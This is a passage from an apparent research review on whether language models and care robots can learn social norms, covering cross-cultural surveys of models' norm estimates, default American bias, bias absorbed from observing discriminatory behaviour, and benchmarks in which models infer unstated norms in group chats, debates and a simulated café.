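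Both systems revise their hypotheses as they go, so they may find a rule that was missing at the start. The Bayesian agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) does this too. It keeps 25 rules in English, has a language model rewrite the weakest after each observation, and accepts a new version only if it scores better. Revision helps only if the model eventually proposes the missing rule. It would probably propose a rule about someone's favourite armchair, but it might not propose an arbitrary norm.

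### Whether the explicit layer is redundant

Someone who thinks pretraining is enough could argue that only weak models need these additions. A current model can list several explanations as it reasons, check each against what it has seen and drop the ones that don't fit. The experiments don't rule this out. Piriyakulkij and colleagues excluded models trained to reason at length, partly because they wanted many plausible guesses rather than one best answer. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3, from 2024, and Sarkar and colleagues used GPT-4. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) describes a way to narrow a model's candidate hypotheses by prompting alone, much as an explicit list does in a Bayesian program.

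The objection may well be right about the arithmetic. If a model weighs evidence as well as Bayes' rule does, the robot doesn't need to run the calculation separately. Its developers would still need to know that the model does this, and they could use the calculation to test it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) uses Bayesian inference this way, to work out how much anyone could have learned from the observations a model received. A developer could do the same in simulated homes and leave the calculation out of the finished robot.

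The objection is weaker against the written norm itself. What a model works out in its reasoning is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it. Robots from different manufacturers can't share weights, but they can read the same written norm about an armchair. Bădică and colleagues observe that developers already surround language models with separate components for memory, planning and tool use, which resembles how earlier researchers built agents.

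A model can also break a rule it knows, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did in Li and colleagues' simulation. A separate program can catch this only if the rule is written in a form the program can read. But such a program would be as brittle as the old expert systems. For example, a strict ban on seating visitors in the armchair would stop the robot from helping a visitor who felt faint into it, even if it was the nearest seat. Recognizing this exception would take the model's general knowledge.

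## Cultural difference and bias in what models have absorbed

A model gets its general knowledge mainly from text, and some societies have produced far more of that text than others. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) reports that around 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. Suppose the maker of the care robot sells it to homes in Ohio, Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Its model probably predicts American norms well, as GPT-4.5 did, but it may be much less accurate about what people accept in the other two countries. Unless someone specifies the country, it may apply American norms in all three homes.

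### Ninety societies compared

Checking this requires ratings of the same behaviour from people in many places. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as eating, singing and flirting, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

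In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling then used these ratings to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario. They asked each question five times and averaged each model's answers.

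The models were good at judging which scenarios people in a society find more acceptable than others. Within each society, their estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But much of this knowledge applies everywhere. People in most societies presumably mind shouting at a funeral more than talking in a park, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the variation between societies as "relatively small". A model could therefore get a high correlation within each society even if it gave the same estimates for all 90.

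To test whether the models' estimates reflected how societies differ, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling compared the societies on one scenario at a time. They measured whether the models got the size of the differences right and whether they got the pattern right. Suppose that people in three societies rate eating on a bus, and three imaginary models estimate each society's average rating.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size of differences | Correlation |
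|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The researchers measure the size of the differences by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates by the standard deviation of the survey averages. They call this ratio "compression", and a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The correlation shows how well the model identifies which societies are stricter, regardless of the size of the differences. Model 1 gets the pattern exactly right but makes the differences too small, while Model 2 gets their size right but confuses A with B.

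The real models resembled Model 3. Averaged over the 150 scenarios, their estimates varied between societies 43% (GPT-5.4) to 49% (GPT-5) as much as people's ratings did. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correcting for chance errors in the survey and in the models' answers raises these figures only a little, to 47–54% for the variation and 0.26–0.40 for the correlation.

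A robot that relied on Model 3 would become stricter about eating when it moved from Society A to Society B, although it should become more lenient. Telling the model to exaggerate cultural differences wouldn't help. If Model 3 doubled its estimates, the sum of its squared errors would rise from 1.82 to 2.48, above the 2.00 it would get by estimating 0 for all three societies.

If a forecaster's estimates correlate with the truth at *r*, their squared error is lowest when they vary *r* times as much as the truth does. The four models' estimates vary more than that, so their weak correlation with the truth is the more serious problem. For a scenario with Gemini's average figures, the model's knowledge of individual societies would reduce squared error by about 9%, compared with giving every society the correct worldwide average. With Claude's figures, it would not reduce the error.

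The models also did much worse compared with individual people than in the American test, where they came closer to the average than nearly every participant. Here GPT-5.4 came closer than 46% of a society's respondents on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. In the society where each model did worst, it came closer than only 2% to 17% of respondents, depending on the model. An ordinary resident of that society would usually be a better guide to its norms than the model, even though this comparison, like the American one, favours the model.

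### Where the models do better and worse

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and badly on much the same behaviours. In general, the models did better on behaviour that people tended to call vulgar. The researchers noticed this in GPT-5's results, preregistered it as a prediction for the other three models, and confirmed it in all three.

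Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar conduct, though they call this provisional because they tested only 15 behaviours. Travel guides, for example, might plausibly warn visitors about kissing in public but not mention reading a newspaper. That would be a disadvantage for the care robot, because residents probably spend much more of the day talking and reading than flirting.

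Errors were also smaller in more developed societies, but most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for how typical a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The relationship therefore does not necessarily show that the models had read more about rich countries.

The survey is an imperfect standard. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students and the average age was 28, so the ratings may be a poor guide to older people's views. The samples weren't nationally representative either, although their answers about belief in God closely matched those from representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 about university students barely improved its correlation, from 0.28 to 0.30, so a mismatch between students and everyone else doesn't explain the poor results.

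OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better. However, GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5 on either measure. The two ran with different reasoning settings, so this is only weak evidence that newer models won't do better.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

The models may have absorbed more about these societies than their answers show. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling say they can't tell from their results whether the information is missing or whether it is there but wasn't elicited or turned into an accurate number. If it is there, a better prompt may be enough, and the case for relying on pretraining is stronger. Otherwise, someone will have to collect the information, or the robot will have to learn it in the home.

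The researchers tried several other ways of asking, including asking how appropriate the behaviour was instead of what people would say on average, and replacing the six-point range with a scale from 0 to 100. The models still made societies look too similar. Within a single society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios varied more than people's did, so avoiding extreme ratings doesn't explain the result.

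Asking in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. The differences between societies also grew, making up 22% to 69% of the shortfall. But some of that increase could come from the languages themselves, for example if "extremely inappropriate" sounds harsher in one than in another. The researchers therefore asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The variation added by using each society's own language matched the real differences better than English prompting did for only two of the four models.

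Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clearer test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. For each scenario, the researchers compared the difference between the two countries in the survey with the difference a model estimated. A slope of 1 would mean the model had fully recovered the surveyed differences. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. None of the models recovered the difference in either language, and switching the care robot to Arabic would not indicate which of the two countries it was in.

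The language of a question can also change a model's moral judgements without making them more accurate. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' judgements shift between languages, but that the shifts only partly match established cultural patterns.

Questionnaires may be a poor way to find out what a model has absorbed. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) point out in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that models often give neutral or safety-aligned answers to direct survey questions. They turned such questions into dilemmas about what to do and measured the probability a model assigned to each answer. They also tried to shift three open models towards four cultures by changing the numbers the models compute internally, without retraining them.

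How well this worked varied considerably, and shifting a model along one dimension of culture also shifted it along another. The two dimensions are also correlated among people, so the linked shift may reflect a real pattern in cultures. But it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to change a robot's attitude to authority without changing anything else.

Broad values also differ from norms about specific behavior, such as singing on a bus, so better methods for eliciting values might not recover the missing differences in norms. Several changes of wording and language produced only small gains, so missing knowledge seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap, but nobody can yet rule out that a better prompt would close it.

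### Whose norms a model uses by default

The manager in Algeria may not think to tell the robot which country it is in. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this case by asking the models to rate the scenarios with no society named, then comparing the answers with each model's estimates for the 90 societies. Three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

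But these answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to each model's answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models were therefore defaulting to a version of American norms that differs somewhat from the real ones. This may be because all four tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than people did, which would bring their answers closer to those of a somewhat stricter society.

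The default is also less distinctively American than it sounds. When no society was named, GPT-5's answers differed by an average of 0.11 points from its estimates for the United States and 0.19 points from its average for all 90 societies, on a scale that spans 5 points. Because the models' estimates vary too little between societies, no default can be very far from their estimates for any society.

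Earlier research found a similar default for broader values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and placed the answers on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

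Naming a country helped on average but sometimes made the match much worse. Across 107 countries and territories, it brought GPT-4o closer to the real values in 71% of cases. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as an average person from Jordan, its distance from Jordan's actual position fell from 4.10 to 0.36. When they named Finland, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, because GPT-4o's default answers had happened to fit Finland well and naming the country replaced them with less accurate ones.

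The pattern persists in more recent models. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested the cultural values of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most favoured the United States when the researchers named no culture. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to it, but the models had trouble with Japan and China. Two of the eight models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a developer's location evidently doesn't guarantee that its models match the local culture.

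Pretraining may not be the only source of the default. According to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Santurkar and others found in 2023 that models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans. Tao and colleagues also suspect that human feedback contributed to a shift towards secular values between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Adding more Algerian text to the pretraining data might therefore do little if later training pushed the model back towards the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

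### How text misrepresents norms

A society can appear often in text and still be badly represented, because outsiders may have written most of it. Ramezani and Xu found signs of this in GPT-3. They compared the probabilities it assigned to the endings of paired sentences, such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". Its scores correlated at 0.85 with ratings collected from English speakers, but at only 0.41 with country-by-country ratings from the World Values Survey. Part of that gap arises because the English speakers rated less contentious topics, such as killing people.

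For countries outside the rich West, GPT-3 also erred in a consistent direction, rating political violence, wife-beating and parents beating their children as more acceptable than people there did. This could happen if English text often links a country with political violence but rarely reports what its people think of that violence. Ramezani and Xu couldn't tell whether the training text lacked these countries' norms or described them from an outsider's point of view. More text would help if the norms were missing, but if the problem is the outsider's point of view, more text by outsiders could make it worse.

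People also leave out what they take for granted. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers don't usually state the obvious. Researchers call the result reporting bias. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that plane crashes appear in the news far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. A model that learned about Algerian care homes from newspapers might learn a lot about scandals and almost nothing about where people sit.

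Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. They asked models for the typical colour of objects, which people seldom mention when it is obvious. But most objects have the same typical colour everywhere, so a model can combine hints from all over its training text. Attitudes can differ between countries, so a model can't use a remark about newspapers in Ohio to work out how Algerians feel about them.

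Text also mixes norms from different decades, which matters in a home where residents formed their habits long ago. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked the models to estimate how people would have rated 120 of the scenarios twenty years earlier, and compared the estimates with a survey from that time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about whether the behaviour had become more acceptable in 65% of the scenarios, and the other three models were right in 46% to 52%. Always guessing "more acceptable" would have been right in 56%.

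Collected judgements can supply some of what text leaves out. Ramezani and Xu trained GPT-2, a small early model, on World Values Survey answers from 80% of the countries. On the remaining countries, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.23 to 0.76. This may overstate what it learned about cultures, because the correlation is calculated over all combinations of topic and country together. A model that learned only how people rate each topic in general could also improve a lot. The training also lowered the model's correlation with English speakers' norms from 0.80 to 0.72.

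For norms that differ between societies, survey data is harder to replace than a general norm bank of American etiquette. A developer could put the 90-society ratings in the robot's prompt, so that the model wouldn't have to infer how Algerians view eating on a bus. However, the data covers only 150 scenarios, none of them set in a care home.

### Whether watching people avoids the bias

A robot that learns norms by watching people in an Algerian common room doesn't need anyone to have written about Algeria. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) offers some support for learning norms this way. In an online cooking game, researchers recorded how many onions players shared for each soup they delivered. Participants who identified as Latino shared more on average than those who identified as White. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered this difference from the players' behaviour alone,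 and the learned reward functions also guided decisions in versions of the game not used in training.

The method learned how generous people were, not how generous they thought people should be. It also learned an average for each group. A robot that applied a group's average to a resident because of their ethnicity would be stereotyping, even if the average was correct.

Behaviour can carry discrimination too. Suppose that staff on the tea round tend to serve residents who share their first language before those who don't, without meaning to. Over 30 rounds, they do this 24 times. The robot considers a norm under which they would do it 80% of the time, and the possibility that there is no norm and the order is random. Ten rounds with eight in the expected order multiply the odds of the norm by

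0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9.

If the norm starts with a probability of 0.05, the robot would give it a probability of 0.94 after 30 rounds, even though the staff might be ashamed to hear it stated.

Removing language from the robot's list of candidate norms might not prevent this. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) describes lending systems that had no data on protected characteristics but learned that people from certain postcodes were likely to default, and warns that robots could make similar inferences. If the residents who get their tea last mostly live along one corridor, the robot could learn to serve that corridor last.

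Reactions would help in this case, because if a new nurse reverses the order and nobody minds, the old order was probably only a habit. But people can discriminate when they punish. Staff might scold one resident for a loud television and ignore the same noise from another. A robot that learned from these sanctions would correctly infer that the group enforces the rule against some people and not others. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a rule enforced this way can be stable.

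A better survey would reveal the models' errors about what Algerians accept, but more observation may not reveal this kind of bias. The robot on the tea round may describe the staff's conduct accurately, so more observation would only make it more confident in the rule it has learned. Someone has to judge the rule unfair before anyone can correct it, and that judgement can't come from the record of behaviour alone.

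How often people do something is still useful evidence of what they approve of. Eriksson and colleagues also asked participants how common each of the 150 scenarios was, and found that average commonness and average appropriateness correlated at 0.84. Commonness therefore leaves about 30% of the variation in appropriateness unexplained. The correlation may be weaker for a robot that counts actual behaviour, because participants only estimated how common each behaviour was, and some may have based that estimate on whether they approved of it, or the reverse.

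Methods that infer goals from behaviour have a related weakness. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain that these methods usually assume people choose nearly the best actions for their goals, whereas real people are systematically short-sighted or averse to risk. The researchers tried learning these biases from data. This sometimes improved the results, but it required an approximate planning program, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases increased it. Even a better version would need some way to distinguish a nurse's prejudice from her goals, since both affect the order in which she pours the tea.

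A robot also learns most from the people it sees most. Residents confined to bed add little to its observations, just as people who never write add little to a training set. A home could partly correct for this with a small survey asking those residents or their relatives what they mind.

Text and behaviour tend to mislead in different ways, so a robot that uses both can check one against the other. The model's general knowledge of fairness might lead the robot to question the order of the tea round, while a month of watching might show that residents of the Algerian home don't mind something the model predicted would bother them.

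## Can models learn an unfamiliar norm from other people's behaviour?

A month of watching helps the robot only if it can infer a rule from what it sees. Three experiments from 2026 measure how well language models do this. Each uses norms that a model's default behaviour wouldn't satisfy, so the model has to learn them from the group.

### Group chats with unstated norms

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) uses 38 synthetic group chats in which the members share a norm that nobody states. In some, people respond to bad news with a practical suggestion and no sympathy. In others, they answer yes-or-no questions with one word, deflect every compliment or never apologise for an obvious mistake. The chats average 27 messages, of which only two or three demonstrate the norm. The model plays one of the members and writes one reply to the last message, which gives it a chance to follow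 or break the norm.

The researchers left out chats whose norm a model would probably have followed anyway. They showed Gemini 3 Pro Preview the last message without the demonstrations, and discarded the chat if the reply followed the norm. This selection lowers the scores, so the scores don't measure how often a model would offend a typical group of friends.

Eight models each wrote three replies per chat, and a model passed a chat if at least two replies followed the norm. With no special instructions, the models passed 33.2% of the chats on average. A hint that there "may be a repeated local pattern or norm present in the conversation" raised the average to 46.1%. A softer instruction to use the earlier messages to understand tone, relationships and local habits made no difference.

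Two models accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%. The other six rose from 30.3% to 33.8% on average, though one of them, Mistral Medium 3.1, got worse.

These figures are rough because there are only 38 chats. The 95% interval for Gemini's score with the hint runs from 71% to 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. To check for favouritism, Winiarek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the replies again, and the overall pattern stayed the same. They also checked 100 of Gemini's verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. In 12 of the 15 disagreements, Gemini had rejected a reply they accepted, so the models' true scores may be somewhat higher.

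Every chat in the test contains a norm, so the test can't show whether the hint would lead a model to see norms where none exist. For example, a care robot told to look for hidden customs might wrongly conclude that tea at four is compulsory.

Nobody in these chats reacts to the model's reply. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark by two of the same researchers, did include reactions. It used live chats of up to eight turns, in which Gemini 3 Flash played the other members and expressed disapproval when the model broke the norm. The disapproval could be a direct rebuke, an indirect remark, a row of disapproving emoji, mockery, a change of subject or silence.

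Six models took part in 1,000 chats each. After the group showed disapproval, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, retracted or changed its manner within three turns 84.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79.7% of the time. The four models with public weights did so 58% to 72% of the time. Models responded this way to 80.4% of direct rebukes but 61.4% of mocking imitations. An apology counts even if the model then repeats the mistake, so these figures measure whether a model detects disapproval more than whether it learns the norm.

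Jacniacki and Bilski looked for evidence of learning in how often the other members had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to commit fewer violations afterwards when they had seen more demonstrations, with rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. The other four models showed no such relationship. Even for the first two, the correlation may partly arise because some norms are easier to follow. A model would tend to break an easy norm less often, and also to break it later, after more demonstrations.

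The norms in this benchmark come in opposing pairs, so no single way of behaving satisfies them all. Models complied 99.3% of the time when the norm was to address people informally, but only 64.3% when it was to address them formally. A model that treats everyone casually would seem socially skilled in the first group even if it had learned nothing about that group.

### Invented norms in a debating community

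The norms in these chats, such as deflecting praise or joking about bad news, are unusual for an assistant, but any large collection of text includes people who behave this way. The model only has to recognise which familiar manner this group prefers. Wynn, Satija and colleagues invented 48 norms for *Reading the Room* that are much less likely to appear in training text. These include using the symbol §, using the word "true" exactly twice, and replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal".

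The norms govern a community of agents that discuss difficult exam questions. Two experienced agents follow the norm and share their reasoning only with others who follow it. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that answers better when it can read the others' reasoning, so it benefits from complying. If its message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." This shows that something was wrong but not what, as when the common room falls silent around the care robot. Over 50 questions, the newcomer watches at first, then gradually takes a larger part.

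Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates and nothing else. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet instead, and it answered fewer than 30% of the exam questions correctly. They then added a normative module, a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- The direct editor rewrites the message to match the experienced agents' past messages, without ever stating a rule.
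- The two-stage editor first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit the description.
- The contrastive module looks for differences between the experienced agents' messages and those for which the newcomer got no answer.
- The "theory of mind" module estimates what each experienced agent believes the norm to be, and combines these estimates with its own guess.

Compliance rose substantially. The direct editor did best, with about 61% of its messages following the norm on average. The two-stage editor's results varied widely by model, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Having to put the norm into words apparently gave the two weaker models another chance to make mistakes.

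Some of the remaining failures had little to do with inferring the norm. Modules followed norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model may correctly infer that a message needs the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The modules' instructions also conflicted with some norms. The theory of mind module instructed its model to ignore differences in length, although one norm was to write fewer than 30 words. The contrastive module required plain text with no special characters, although many norms required a symbol or an emoji.

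Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". Modules copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm most reliably also copied the habits most. In one run, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the theory of mind module's description of the norm correctly included the bolt but also required a star, "side" and "velmish". The two designs that used the refusals as evidence copied the habits somewhat less.

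Copying every habit can be sensible when a refusal gives no reason and an extra star does no harm, because the agent is then unlikely to leave out the habit that matters. Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside. To find out whether models do the same, the researchers limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the experienced agents habits that use many words. One was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would take up about half the limit.

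The models did not become more selective. Nearly every combination of module and model answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, which had done best until then, both measures fell by more than half.

An agent that always copies everything also can't learn which behaviours matter. Suppose people reply only to messages that follow a norm, and the norm is one of four habits. A newcomer that includes all four in every message will always get a reply, so it will never learn which one is required. If it includes only two, whether it gets a reply shows which pair contains the norm, and a second message with one habit from that pair identifies it. The newcomer would risk one or two refusals. A care robot that knocks before entering a room and hums like the nurse it learned from could find out just as easily whether humming is required by knocking and then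 entering without humming.

### Arbitrary norms in a simulated café

Li and colleagues wanted to see whether models could learn norms by watching where others go and what gets them punished. Their community occupies a grid of squares laid out as a café, where the newcomer has to reach a counter, seat or other target and then leave. Between five and nine other agents go about their own business. The 50 possible norms fall into four families:

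- Access norms restrict where anyone may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when an agent may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms divide up shared resources, for example by giving each group of agents its own door, according to shirt colour.

At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent get a red cross for breaking it. After each step, the model writes down its current guess at the norm. After 200 steps, it has to rely on its last guess in new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

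Claude Opus 5 finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. In buildings the models had never seen, such as a bank or a library, Opus 5 did so in 51.3% of episodes and Sol in 40.7%, so these two had learned more than a set of routes through the café.

Counting only the best result for each norm, people reached 88.0%, close to the 90.7% Sol reached when the researchers told it the norm. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The norms are therefore learnable, but a typical participant may have done considerably worse.

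The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after others behaved acceptably. In one episode, Sol concluded that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. Sol revised this belief only when it received a red cross for one of its own moves.

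A Bayesian learner would have abandoned that rule much earlier. The community punished every violation, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the rule. Even if the community had punished only one violation in twenty, each unpunished move would have been 0.95 times as likely if Sol's rule were in force as if it weren't, and 173 of them would have divided the odds of the rule by about 7,000.

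The format of the evidence may have contributed to this. Besides a picture of the current step, the models received a written record of the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones. The record included everyone's positions but only the newcomer's red crosses. A model could keep track of what had happened to others only by writing it into its reasoning or its statement of the norm. Even so, Sol could have noticed the problem without much memory, since others broke its supposed rule about three times per step.

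Models also inferred too many rules. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate rules and had Sol compare them with the true norm. Of Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it, and another 29% just restated the task. For example, when the norm was a queue that bent to the left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added rules about areas to avoid and how to leave. These additions did little harm in this test because a model can obey a needless restriction and still finish without a violation, but a care-home robot that needlessly avoided half the common room would soon be a nuisance.

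### Learning a norm or copying a habit

A model could succeed in the café by copying the other agents without working out which of their behaviour matters. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. Depending on the norm, the agents all left by the same door or paused after every move. Sol still scored 100% on six of the norms, and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a door. In one, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

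This seems to contradict *Reading the Room*, in which models copied habits freely, but the two experiments differ in many ways, as the table shows. The table also includes the group chats.

| | Winiarek and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | Gemma 3 4B, with modules running on other models, such as Gemma 4 31B | Seven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
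| Task | Reply once in a group chat | Answer exam questions with others | Reach a target and leave |
| Examples from others | Two or three messages that follow the norm | Many messages, all following the norm | Many moves, a few of them violations |
| Response to a violation | None | "No response." | Red cross on the offender |
| Prompt mentions a norm | In one of four versions | In most modules, but not with memory alone | Always |

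The kind of sanction probably matters most. A red cross marks one move by one agent, while a refusal applies to a whole message, and anything from the message's first word to its length may have broken the norm. The newcomer in the café can also see others get punished. The experienced debaters never break the norm, so a newcomer to the debate can learn what is forbidden only from refusals of its own messages.

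The researchers also measured different things. In the debates, they counted every habit the newcomer copied, whether or not it also followed the norm. In the café, they checked whether Sol still succeeded and which norm it inferred. Copying the pauses would probably have slowed Sol down without making it fail. The test with the shared door is more informative, because each newcomer was assigned a door and would have failed the task by leaving through another. Sol evidently didn't copy the others' choice of door in that test.

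Sol had also mastered all eight norms before the habits appeared, so the test covers only cases where it had found the evidence clear. Models may copy much more when they are unsure. Opus 5's long lists of needless rules suggest that unsure models at least form mistaken beliefs in the café too. The debates mostly used weaker models. Some also had instructions that encouraged copying, since the direct editor's only task was to make messages consistent with the patterns in earlier ones.

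The results are therefore compatible. A strong model can ignore an irrelevant habit when the sanction shows exactly which action was wrong, whereas weaker models with a vague sanction copy whatever they see. These two studies don't show whether the model or the sanction makes the difference. It would help to rerun the café experiment with a general silence instead of a red cross, or to test Sol in the debates. Care home sanctions are more like those in the debates, because residents seldom point to the exact movement that annoyed them.

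### Missing ability or a missing hint

A model may fail to follow a norm because it can't work out what the norm is or because it doesn't look for one. A single sentence in the robot's instructions could fix the second problem. In the group chats, the strongest models often failed because they didn't look for a norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify most of the norms, but usually only after the hint. Winiarek and colleagues also told models to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the response. This could bring scores close to 100%, but the researchers left it out of their main results because it gives away how the test works.

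The objection that a prompt gives away the test matters less to someone who builds care robots, because they can put any instructions they like into every robot. For them, the score with the hint is a better guide to what a well-designed robot could do than the score without it. But the hint barely helped the other six models on average, which suggests that most of their problem had another cause. The instruction to imitate also works because each chat contains a close precedent for the reply. A robot that has only seen residents pass the armchair has no precedent for what to do when a visitor asks to borrow the cushion.

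The newcomer's failure in the debates with memory alone is harder to interpret. Its instructions didn't mention a norm and were only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, which might lead a polite model to apologise or ask a friendlier question. In most of the modules, the models were told explicitly that a norm existed. The improvement may come partly from that information and partly from the separate editing step. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. To show that one extra sentence about norms isn't enough, they would need to test a newcomer with that sentence and the same memory.

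The café provides better evidence of a missing ability. Every model was told that a social norm might apply, that a red cross meant a violation, and that it should infer the norm. Sol still succeeded 46.7 percentage points less often than when it knew the norm. Better prompting might close some of this gap, for instance by asking the model to list possible rules and cross off those that others break without punishment. The output limit of 4,048 tokens per step may also have restricted the models' reasoning. But a model that has to be told how to use evidence from other people's behaviour lacks part of normative competence.

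The café task is a less useful test of norm learning for weaker models. Llama 3.2 11B scored only 3.0% even when violations didn't count, so its score of zero when they did count doesn't show whether it could learn a norm.

### Teaching models to learn norms

Training might supply the ability if it is missing. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms, then tested whether it could learn the other 17 by interacting with the community. They trained it separately for each family, so the new norms were always of a kind it had practised. They compared several kinds of practice. In one, the model read a record of the community's behaviour and chose the true norm from a list. In another, it chose its own next move. In a third, it judged whether another agent's move would break the norm.

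Before training, the model succeeded in none of the test episodes. Training it both to choose moves and to judge others' moves worked best, raising success to seven of 51 episodes (13.7%). The next-best method succeeded in two, but these numbers are so small that the difference between the methods is uncertain.

The training improved the skills the model practised. Its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9% at judging other agents' moves under norms it hadn't seen before, where guessing would give 50%, and from 16.6% to 47.0% at choosing the right norm from a list. But the model made little use of these skills when it had to discover a norm while doing a task. Its stated beliefs still hardly changed after it watched others behave well or get punished.

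This is weak evidence about what training could do for a larger model. Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 23.5% on the task itself before training, so some of its training went into learning to get around the café. A stronger model that already navigates easily might benefit more from the same training. Hadfield's proposal to train models on examples of good and bad reasoning about norms also remains open, because the researchers rewarded correct answers and moves, not the reasoning behind them.

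### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether a dedicated norm-learning method would do better than a language model. Li and colleagues included a baseline that wasn't a language model, but it was a deep Q-network, a general reinforcement learner that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. They trained a new one on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of two versions succeeded in 12.7% of episodes.

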